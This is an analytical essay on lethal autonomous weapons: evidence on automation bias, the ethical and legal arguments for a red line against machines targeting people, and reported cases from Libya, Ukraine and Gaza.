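Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from civilian work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites an earlier meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An officer who can approve a target with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it is in a similar position.

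Automation bias is weaker in some settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. When other studies of experts doing such tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker. Officers who approve targets are experts with a great deal at stake, so results from online workers probably overstate how biased these officers are.

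The best military evidence so far supports this, with some reservations. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each cadet answered, received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

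In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

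The researchers also reported the opposite error, with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. This would mean that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. The researchers note that in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

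But the 45% is hard to interpret. The analysis includes about as many trials as it would if the researchers had kept every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer may have counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

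The stakes were also low, since the cadets earned a small course bonus for taking part. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments with a more violent premise. People identified enemies and civilian allies in a simulation and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's feedback was random, and it reduced their accuracy by about 20%, but they were less willing to change a judgement from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

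In both studies, people formed their own view before they received advice. This probably made them more resistant to it, because they had an answer to defend. An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets usually sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one.

The cadet experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm. A supervisor with a veto is especially prone to these errors. If the software selects the harvester with high confidence, it does not prompt the supervisor for a decision, and the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor notices the mistake.

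## Why the targeting of people by machines is called a moral red line

Guterres and Spoljaric do not say in their appeal why machines must not target people, and their officials added little explanation. *Autonomous weapons and killer robots* (Kampmark, 2026) quotes Régimbal as calling weapons that take lives without human control and judgement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". Such a reaction may be a sign that something is wrong, but it is not an argument. Philosophers and lawyers had already made the main arguments, mostly between 2007 and 2018.

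A red line is a limit that holds whatever one might gain by crossing it. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, separates two questions about machines that kill people: "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" If the only problem is that machines confuse farmers with fighters, better engineering might solve it and remove the reason for the line. An absolute line needs an argument that machines should not kill people even if they do it accurately.

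### Dignity

Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a stretch of enemy trench. The drone finds a soldier and kills him. He was a lawful target, there were no civilians nearby, and a human sniper would have fired too. According to the dignity argument, the drone's attack still wronged him:

1. Even when an army may lawfully kill someone, it owes that person recognition as a human being, so somebody has to consider whether to take that life.
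2. A machine cannot do this, because it does not understand what a life is.
3. Therefore an army that lets a machine decide to kill a person violates that person's dignity, however accurate the machine is.

Human Rights Watch defends the second premise by pointing out that machines are not living beings, and adds that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Heyns emphasises that a machine's victim cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. He concedes that soldiers in modern wars seldom get the chance to make such an appeal, but he thinks the hope of mercy matters in itself. In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler showed mercy where a drone programmed to attack bombers would have attacked. He caught up with a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

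The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) sums up the argument as the view that it matters how people are killed, not only whether they are. The laws of war already reflect this to some extent, since a soldier may shoot an enemy but may not gas or blind him. Those bans concern what a weapon does to the body, but a bullet from an autonomous drone causes no more suffering than one from a sniper. The ICRC acknowledges that the objection to autonomous weapons is unusual because it also concerns the process that leads to the attack.

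The most obvious reply is that armies have long killed people without recognising them. A gun crew that shells a map square may never see anyone in it, and the shell cannot show mercy either. If shelling the trench respects the soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why using the drone does not. *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes this reply to the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. It calls the difference he sees between these and accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey (2018) also found that other weapons compromise human dignity. It found the concept of dignity ambiguous and recommended that opponents of autonomous weapons not rely on it alone.

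Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison, because a mine also "selects" its victim after the soldier who laid it has left. Heyns claimed in a 2013 report to the United Nations that governments banned landmines partly because machines should not have power over life and death. In its paper, the ICRC attributes the ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects, which arose because armies could not control how long they stayed active. That explanation is closer to the campaigners' arguments at the time, which were mostly about farmers and children who lost their legs years after a war had ended, and much less about the dignity of soldiers.

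Heyns can answer the comparison with artillery, because the gun crew's commander decided to fire at a particular place and time, with some idea of who was there. Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process, but "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". He even accepts that people might have enough control if they only program the weapon and can override it in time. This standard allows artillery, but it also weakens the red line. Heyns might be satisfied if the officer watches the drone over the trench and has time to call it off, even though the drone is still an autonomous weapon and a machine is still targeting humans.

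The American philosopher Peter Asaro takes a stricter position in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), arguing that a person must judge whether lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case". A general can delegate this judgement to a sergeant, because the sergeant is also a responsible human being, but nobody can delegate it to a machine. Asaro compares this with a court, where he thinks we should not accept a computer in place of a judge, however well it performed, because justice consists partly in humans considering a person's case.

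This would be an absolute line, but the comparison with a court is strained. A human enemy does not give the soldier in the trench a hearing either, and may lawfully shoot him in his sleep. Asaro also has to explain why one decision to shell twenty men counts as considering each of their lives, while one decision to send a drone against them does not. The officer who orders the shelling does know where the shells will land, but if Asaro relies on that, the moral difference lies in how much the officer knows, and an officer who sends a drone to a short trench for five minutes may know nearly as much.

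Heyns's legal comparisons have a similar weakness. He likens programming a weapon to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. But criminal courts judge individuals, while the laws of war let armies attack enemy soldiers because of the group they belong to. He also cites the German Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. That ruling protected innocent passengers, and the court did not see the same violation if only the attackers were on board.

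The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman thought that the moral objection rests on a principle "that one either accepts or does not". In answering them, Asaro argued that the laws of war already presuppose human judgement. They do, but their drafters had no alternative to human judgement, so their assumption doesn't show that they would have prohibited one.

### Responsibility

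Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be to blame if a robot committed what would normally be a war crime. In his best-known example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He argues as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly take the blame when it kills people unlawfully.
2. The designers cannot, because they built the machine to make its own choices. The commander cannot, because the orders did not determine whom it would attack. The machine cannot, because punishing it would be pointless.
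3. Therefore armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow imagined a much more sophisticated machine than the ones armies have been buying. In his example, the aircraft has reasons, though bad ones, for bombing the column. A munition that searches a valley for howitzers only compares sensor data with a target profile. The officer who launches it has approved the profile, the area and the time limit, and can answer for those choices much as a mortar crew answers for where it aims.

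Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, makes a similar point about the whole chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people who give, pass on and carry out orders. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would ensure that there is somebody to punish, but it would not necessarily be fair to imprison a general for something that nobody could have foreseen.

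A better reply is that we do not normally demand a culprit for every wrongful death. If a shell with a faulty fuse lands on a house, investigators ask whether the factory tested its fuses and whether the crew took reasonable care. If they did, the deaths are tragic but nobody is guilty of a crime. Armies could treat autonomous weapons the same way, holding engineers responsible for the tested error rate and commanders responsible for using the weapon outside the conditions in which it was tested.

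Heyns was less optimistic in his report to the United Nations. Commanders are responsible for a subordinate's crimes if they knew or should have known about them, and a commander may not understand a weapon's programming well enough for a court to find that they did. But he wrote that states could address this by assigning responsibility before each use, fitting the weapons with recorders and reviewing the footage whenever someone dies. A recording might make it easier to establish what happened than it is after a firefight between soldiers.

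The responsibility argument is therefore strongest against weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. It applies whether they target people or radars, since an unpredictable anti-radar weapon could also destroy a hospital. It is a good argument for banning unpredictable weapons, but it does not explain why targeting people in particular is a moral red line.

### Acting for the right reasons

The ICRC's ethics paper also raises a problem of responsibility. After the drone has attacked the trench, the officer can explain what caused a particular soldier's death, namely that he matched the target profile, but may not be able to give a reason for killing that man in those circumstances.

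Three American philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, argue that it matters morally why someone kills, as well as whom. A machine cannot act for the right reasons, they say, so something is wrong with its attacks even when it picks the same targets as a good soldier. An example of two soldiers shows why this view is attractive. Both obey every rule and shoot only lawful targets, but one wants to defend her country and the other enlisted because he enjoys killing. Most of us would not want him in the army, even if he shot exactly the same people as she did.

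They also argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules that a computer could follow. This argument has held up less well, because engineers can now train software on examples without writing out the rules. Whether a machine could match human judgements is therefore an empirical question, which the impossibility of writing such rules does not settle.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this objection and Sparrow's as incoherent, because they treat the machine as making real decisions without being responsible for them. If the drone does not decide anything, the relevant reasons belong to the people who built and sent it. The officer had a good reason for using the drone to attack the trench, which was to stop the enemy from firing on a village.

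This argument is mostly convincing for present weapons, but it does not quite answer the ICRC. The officer had a general reason to attack the trench. If one of the soldiers had thrown away his ammunition and was about to desert, a human attacker who noticed might have let him go, and the officer's reason does not cover killing him anyway. But a shell would have killed him too. The gap between a general reason and a particular death exists in most modern warfare, though a long search by a drone can widen it.

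Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also make a weaker claim than a red line requires. They regard autonomous weapons as *pro tanto* impermissible, meaning there is a real moral reason against using them, but stronger reasons could outweigh it. If such weapons saved enough civilians, that would outweigh the objection.

### Lower barriers to war

In the 2023 appeal, which the ICRC published, Guterres and Spoljaric warned that autonomous weapons may lower the threshold for conflict by making it seem less risky. The argument is that governments avoid some wars because their own soldiers would die and voters would object, and that sending machines removes much of this deterrent and so would lead to more wars. Heyns noted that the total number of deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people.

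But body armour, field hospitals and high-altitude bombers also make war less dangerous for the side that has them, and few people think an army should leave its soldiers exposed to discourage its government from going to war. Heyns answered this objection by distinguishing between reducing a risk and removing it. He called it one-sided killing when one side is in no danger, and doubted that "war" was still the right word.

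That distinction is reasonable, but remotely piloted drones already remove almost all danger to the pilot, who sits in a control station thousands of kilometres away, so replacing the pilot with software protects nobody new. Autonomy could still make war easier, because one person could launch hundreds of weapons that would keep working when the enemy jammed their radio links. Heyns also feared that an enemy who found no soldiers to fight would attack civilians in the country that sent the machines. Nobody has tested these forecasts about how governments and insurgents will behave well enough to be confident in them.

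The argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war does not depend on what they attack. A fleet that destroyed only tanks and radars would protect its owner's soldiers just as well as one that attacked infantry. It might tempt governments even more, since they could promise voters a war without deaths. Someone worried mainly about that threshold should want limits on how many autonomous weapons a country may have, which the red line does not set.

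### Whether machines could be more humane

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a moral case for autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes murder civilians because they are afraid, exhausted or out for revenge, and a machine feels none of this. It also doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a stranger reaching into a coat may shoot at once to stay alive, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Arkin proposed giving military robots an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that broke the laws of war.

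Heyns took this more seriously than many opponents of autonomous weapons do. He called human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and pointed out that robots do not rape, and do not torture unless someone programs them to. He also mentioned the argument that armies might have a duty to use machines that complied better than people, much as some human rights groups have urged armies to use precision bombs when they have them.

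Asaro replied that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear that leads to mistakes. He also asked why software that is good at recognising civilians should fire the weapon when it could advise a person instead. But remote control fails when the enemy jams the link, which is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. His point about advice is stronger, although people take time to decide and sometimes reject correct advice, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

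A machine that feels no anger also feels no pity, and it will not refuse an order to shoot prisoners. Arkin's argument works best for crimes that soldiers commit against their commanders' wishes, but many of the worst massacres were official policy, and the killers were often calm. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons would make such killing easier, because official authorisation and routine already erode moral restraint and the technology amplifies both. It also objects that the moral case for these weapons too often rests on an idealised picture of them.

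There is so far little evidence that machines are better than soldiers at distinguishing lawful targets from other people. In 2018 the ICRC called the claim contentious because evidence was lacking, and the error rates of public recognition software in unfamiliar places are not encouraging. But machines could improve, and a moral line that is supposed to last should not depend on how accurate they are. Such improvement would weaken some arguments for the line much more than others.

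| Argument | If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers | Would it support an absolute line? |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity (Asaro) | Unaffected | Yes |
| Dignity (Heyns) | Unaffected | Only against weapons without meaningful human control |
| Responsibility | Weaker, because there would be fewer wrongful deaths to answer for | No |
| Acting for the right reasons | Still an objection, but the lives saved might outweigh it | No |
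| Lower barriers to war | Possibly stronger, because clean wars are easier to sell | No |

Anyone who treats the red line as absolute has to accept that more civilians might die as a result. Suppose soldiers would kill 200 civilians while taking a town and machines would kill 100. An army that kept to the line would let 100 more civilians die so that no machine decided whom to kill. Heyns accepts this. He argues that the right to life protects a dignified life rather than bare survival, so saving lives does not automatically outweigh dignity. The 100 civilians who would die for this principle might well disagree.

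A defender of the line could answer that nobody will ever be offered such a neat choice. Armies would test their own machines and have good reason to exaggerate the results. They would then send the machines into places where nobody had tested them. Given how badly people predict what software will do in a war, a firm rule may be wiser than weighing each case. The line may therefore be worth keeping as a policy even if it is not an absolute moral truth. That is probably the best defence of the line, but evidence could eventually refute it.

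### Why people and tanks are treated differently

A tank usually has a crew of three or four, and a munition that destroys it will probably kill them. The software does not recognise them as people or consider their lives, so if being killed this way violates the dignity of a soldier in a trench, it should violate theirs too. Heyns says that a person is even more clearly reduced to an object when they are an incidental casualty. The ICRC's paper concedes that weapons aimed at objects kill people inside and near them, and that its ethical concerns might limit those weapons too.

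One possible difference is that a tank crew can climb out and run, and a munition that targets only tanks should then ignore them. An infantryman has no similar way to escape a munition that targets people. But this difference does little to help a crew that never hears the munition coming.

The practical differences are more persuasive. A person's legal status can change within seconds, while a tank remains a military object. A weapon that finds people is also easy to misuse. A government could turn it on demonstrators, against whom a weapon that finds only tanks would be of little use. A rule that covered every object with people in or near it would put off governments with navies, much as a blanket ban would.

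The 1997 landmine treaty is a precedent for such a compromise. It bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, although those kill drivers and passengers. Few people would say a truck driver's life is worth less than a pedestrian's, but governments drew the line where they could agree and where it would save many civilians. The proposed line between people and objects makes most sense as the same kind of compromise.

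### The Martens clause

Lawyers who want to connect these moral arguments to existing law usually cite the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, proposed it to cover whatever the new rules left out, after delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Under the modern version, in the Additional Protocols of 1977, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies.

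The clause at least rules out the argument that armies may do anything that no treaty forbids. Lawyers disagree about whether it does more. Heyns called it a binding rule and wrote that it prohibits weapons that offend the public conscience. The ICRC says more cautiously that there is debate over whether the clause is a legal test for weapons or an ethical guideline.

The International Court of Justice could have used the Martens Clause as a test in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges praised the clause as an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but they did not conclude that nuclear weapons are illegal in every circumstance. If the clause did not settle whether a weapon that can destroy a city is legal, it is unlikely to outlaw a drone that shoots one soldier. It is more useful as a reason for governments to write a new rule, which is how the ICRC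 used the "conscience of humanity" when it campaigned against blinding lasers.

### What the public thinks

The ICRC warns that opinion polls are not the same as the dictates of the public conscience, since people can answer without thinking much about the question or without understanding what an autonomous weapon is. Its paper still reviews several surveys, all from before autonomous functions spread widely in the war in Ukraine.

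In 2011, Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos found that 81% of respondents rejected autonomous weapons and 10% supported them. For remotely controlled drones, 53% were opposed and 35% in favour, so at least part of the opposition was to autonomy itself rather than to armed robots in general. Respondents gave three main reasons for their opposition: humans should remain responsible, the technology might endanger civilians, and humans should always make life-or-death decisions. Better technology would address only the concern about civilians.

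The Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed 1,000 people from 49 countries in 2015. It found that 67% wanted to ban all types of autonomous weapon and 85% opposed using them for "offensive purposes". When asked to imagine themselves as the target, 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remotely controlled weapon than an autonomous one. This gives some support to the dignity argument, although people may also have assumed that a human operator would be more likely to spare them. The survey averaged about 20 respondents per country, which is too few to show much about opinion in any one country.

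The polling company Ipsos surveyed a much larger sample in 2017: 11,500 people in 25 countries. Overall, 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them, but opinion varied widely between countries.

| Country | Opposed to autonomous weapons, Ipsos 2017 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 69% |
| Peru | 67% |
| Spain | 66% |
| Argentina | 66% |
| United States | 45% |
| China | 36% |
| India | 31% |

Russians were the most opposed, at 69%, but this evidently did not bind their government. In the United States, China and India, opponents were a minority, though that does not mean that most people there were in favour. With 69% opposed in Russia and 31% in India, it is not very clear what the "public conscience" requires.

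None of these results shows whether people object to the process or expect worse consequences. A 2017 survey by Ilse Verdiesen of Delft University of Technology came closer to separating the two. It covered the American public and civilian and military staff at the Dutch defence ministry. When respondents compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences, a lack of respect for human dignity was one of their main objections to the autonomous weapons. The military and the public were about equally concerned, so the objection does not come only from people unfamiliar with military operations.

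The objection may still depend on circumstances. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, reported in 2016 that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. A government would be deciding whether to use the weapons in those same circumstances.

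## Whether the line has already been crossed

Guterres and Spoljaric warned in August 2026 that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously, but some people thought the warning came too late. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that autonomous machines had already killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". In September, the cybersecurity strategist Matthew Rosenquist wrote in *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026) that both Russia and Ukraine were using autonomous weapons.

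Gisel of the ICRC, however, knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had targeted people. The Associated Press (AP) reported more broadly that the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. That is hard to reconcile with the appeal, in which Guterres and Spoljaric mention the "development and use" of such weapons, or with Gisel's remark that armies already use them. The AP probably meant use against people. McAuliffe (2026), a former CIA official, also implies that the line has not yet been crossed. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, he worries that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting".

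Some of the bolder claims are weaker than they first appear. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) is an interview with Sparrow, the philosopher who asked who would be to blame for a robot's war crimes. Despite the title, the magazine's editors write in the introduction that AI is directing weapons with "minimal human oversight", which still implies some oversight. Much of the disagreement is about what would count as crossing the line.

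### What would count

Guterres and Spoljaric can hardly have meant the line in its broadest sense, in which an army crosses it whenever a device kills someone without an operator. Soldiers were already using mines that did this in the nineteenth century, so armies would have crossed the line long ago, not be "close" to crossing it now.

A narrower reading requires software that chooses among objects, as ships' defensive guns do. During an exercise in October 1989, an automatic gun on the American ship USS El Paso hit a target drone and fired at it again as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

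The appeal's wording best fits software that chooses among people. A weapon does this if its target profile describes a human being, perhaps one carrying a rifle, and the software picks which matching person to attack. A weapon that destroys a radar has not chosen among people merely because somebody was standing next to the radar.

A cautious reader may also want proof that someone was killed this way, verified by a person with no stake in the answer. An army could cross the line without such proof ever emerging.

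The last possibility is that the line is a shared rule, which is crossed only when armies routinely ignore it. The ban on chemical weapons survived Syria's use of sarin because most governments treated the attacks as crimes. By the same logic, one secret test of an autonomous weapon would not show that armies had abandoned the idea that people should choose whom to kill, but thousands of autonomous attacks would.

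### The Kargu-2 in Libya

For several years the standard example of a killer robot was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel said that piloted drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Newspapers around the world then reported that a robot might have hunted people for the first time.

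The panel is a good source for the drone's presence in Libya because it was monitoring an arms embargo and needed to find out which weapons had reached the country and who had sent them. It had much less reason to investigate how soldiers operated the drone on a particular occasion.

The panel's report does not establish whether the drones attacked autonomously. A drone programmed to attack without a link to its operator may still have had one at the time. The panel also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" Haftar's forces, which sounds more like human control. It listed the Kargu-2 together with piloted drones and other munitions, so it is unclear which weapon hit which convoy. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or say whether the drones were targeting trucks or people.

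Özgür Güleryüz, the chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM would have reason to say this even if it were false, but nobody has published evidence against it. The Libyan case shows that an army had a weapon that may have been able to select and attack targets without an operator.

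### Drones that finish an attack alone

In the war in Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by video link, but the picture often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or the enemy jams the radio. Both armies have responded with software for what soldiers call the "last mile". The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the link breaks.

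Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article, describes Ukrainian drones of this kind, including one called the Bumblebee, as able to attack a target on their own in the final stage. By then a person, not the machine, has already chosen the truck. But once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack if, for example, a stretcher party runs up to the truck.

The distinction is harder to draw in practice. Smoke may hide the truck for two seconds, and when it clears there may be two trucks. If the software locks on to the wrong one, a machine has picked the target by accident, without anyone noticing. Nobody counts these cases, and there could be many.

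Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. It cited a New York Times Magazine article from 31 December 2025, apparently the same one that Charter 97 summarised a week later. Drones that finish an attack on their own are good evidence that autonomy is spreading, but they do not show that software is choosing which people to attack, and the campaign did not claim that they do.

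Drones that coordinate with each other can also appear more independent than they are. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* retells a 2025 Wall Street Journal account in which three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position at night and worked out among themselves when to strike. People still set the target, according to Swarmer, the Ukrainian company that developed the software.

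### The test near Chasiv Yar

The best candidate for a crossing is a test that became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako of Cambridge University, Ukrainian forces launched ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The drones switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they killed at least two Russian soldiers.

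The only source for all of this is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. His account is awkward for his own government, which is a reason to believe it. But he also builds drones, and the claim could attract some customers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to.

Even if the account is true, neither Mako nor Castellanos-Jankiewicz says what the software was trained to detect. Mako treats the soldiers as the targets, which would mean the software was choosing among people, but drones searching for vehicles could also have killed two soldiers sitting in one. If the drones attacked everything they found, the officer who picked the field made a decision much like a gunner's, except that the drones then searched the field for whatever was in it.

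Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Mako reports that Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, but Ukrainian units openly use software that takes over in the last mile, so the rule, if it exists, cannot cover that software. The official position barely covers testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous AI. The tests were in Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), and nobody had reported deaths from them.

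Ukraine could therefore have carried out the test near Chasiv Yar without contradicting its claim that it does not field such weapons. Ars Technica, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to, called it a "one-time test". If Kokhanovskyy is right, an army crossed the line two years before Guterres and Spoljaric said it was close to being crossed, but did not go on to use such weapons regularly.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

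Rosenquist's opinion piece is about a different attack, and he took the facts from the New York Times. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes how a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, crashed into a wall and exploded. The dead were Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

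Two details changed between the report and the opinion piece. Rosenquist wrote that the drone struck the petrol station and that its operators had programmed it to fly towards "the area". In Kramer's account, they programmed it to fly to one particular petrol station, but it never got there. The software was meant to select an object at the station, "most likely propane tanks", once the drone was close. Kramer's account therefore gives people a larger part in choosing the target than Rosenquist's does.

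Ukrainian investigators had reasons to think that nobody was flying the drone. The Molniya drones they recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas. About six of them flew together in the fatal attack, and none was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. These facts make it very unlikely that a pilot was controlling the drones by radio.

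The evidence does not yet show that software chose the target. Some older drones also need no pilot, because they fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The Nvidia computer also compared stored pictures of the terrain with the camera's view to keep the drone on course. Investigators might find the same computer in a drone that could navigate but not recognise a propane tank.

The code on the computer is the more important evidence. The Russians had not encrypted it, and Ukrainian officials said it showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. Outsiders have to trust these officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. Meduza pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article.

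The Ukrainian account is probably right that Russia has been experimenting with autonomous drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Local officers said that Russia had been testing such drones on Zaporizhzhia since May, targeting petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. But no published evidence shows that this drone's software had selected a tank before the drone hit the wall, and a drone with an ordinary autopilot could have hit the same wall.

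Some people would not call this an autonomous choice of target. A pilot who picks a house has chosen the target even if the missile picks the window, whereas if an officer picks only a town and the drone picks the house, the drone has chosen it. A petrol station with a few tanks is closer to the first case. The Ukrainian drone expert Vadym Kushnikov described the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". That fits the evidence better than the description from Colonel Minaiev, who told Kramer that "we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie" in a few years.

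Under either description, the drone was targeting an object, not people. Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died because they were near the wall. As with the ship's gun in 1989, the deaths followed from a machine's attack on an object. If the Russians had no military reason to attack a petrol station, the people who programmed the flight broke existing law.

The claim that this was a "first" grew as the story spread. Bondar said it would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called it the first time that Russia had killed anyone without a human in the loop, but Russian landmines also kill that way. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, called it apparently the first documented case in the war of an autonomous weapon choosing its own target. The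 headline of Dubow (2026), *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, omits most of these qualifications. The test near Chasiv Yar, if it happened, came two years earlier.

Nvidia replied that the computer is a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups, and that the company does not sell it in Russia. Nvidia conceded that resellers offer it widely, and said it cannot track each device.

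Staples also warned that nothing stops the next drone from being trained on people. Kramer mentions "river", "military truck" and "person" as categories that developers can teach such a system. Developers would mostly need different training pictures to turn a drone that hunts propane tanks into one that hunts people. Teaching it to tell a soldier from a civilian would be much harder, but an army that sends drones against petrol stations may not require that distinction.

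### Armed sentries

Border sentry guns have been technically close to the line for longer than drones have. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 for South Korea's border with the North. It detects people with cameras and heat sensors and can fire a machine gun at them. Recognising a combatant is easier there than almost anywhere else, because the army treats anyone who walks through the demilitarised zone as a possible enemy. Some journalists reported that the gun could fire on its own, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that it could detect people automatically but not shoot at them automatically.

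Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, was more candid about its Super aEgis II, a gun turret that can hit a person several kilometres away. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically. Customers then asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake, so an operator now has to unlock it and give the order to fire. DoDAAM could presumably reverse this change. Israel has used remote-controlled guns on the border with Gaza since about 2008, but soldiers in a control room choose the targets and pull the trigger.

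No one has confirmed that any of these sentry guns killed a person without an operator's decision. This is some evidence against the idea that armies will let weapons make that decision as soon as the technology allows it. It is weaker evidence about drones. A sentry gun stands still and can have a cable that the enemy cannot jam, so keeping a soldier in charge has few drawbacks. Over the front in Ukraine, jamming may mean that a drone either attacks without a pilot or does not attack.

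### Gaza and Iran

Decision-support systems do not formally cross the line, but their critics argue that a person's approval can be so hasty that the machine is effectively making the choice.

Kampmark writes that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to generate 37,000 human targets and rate them by their links to armed groups. A program called the Gospel produced further target lists, and one called Where's Daddy? tracked people before a strike. Kampmark accuses the army of "laziness" in deferring to these systems. Kampmark's source is an April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers.

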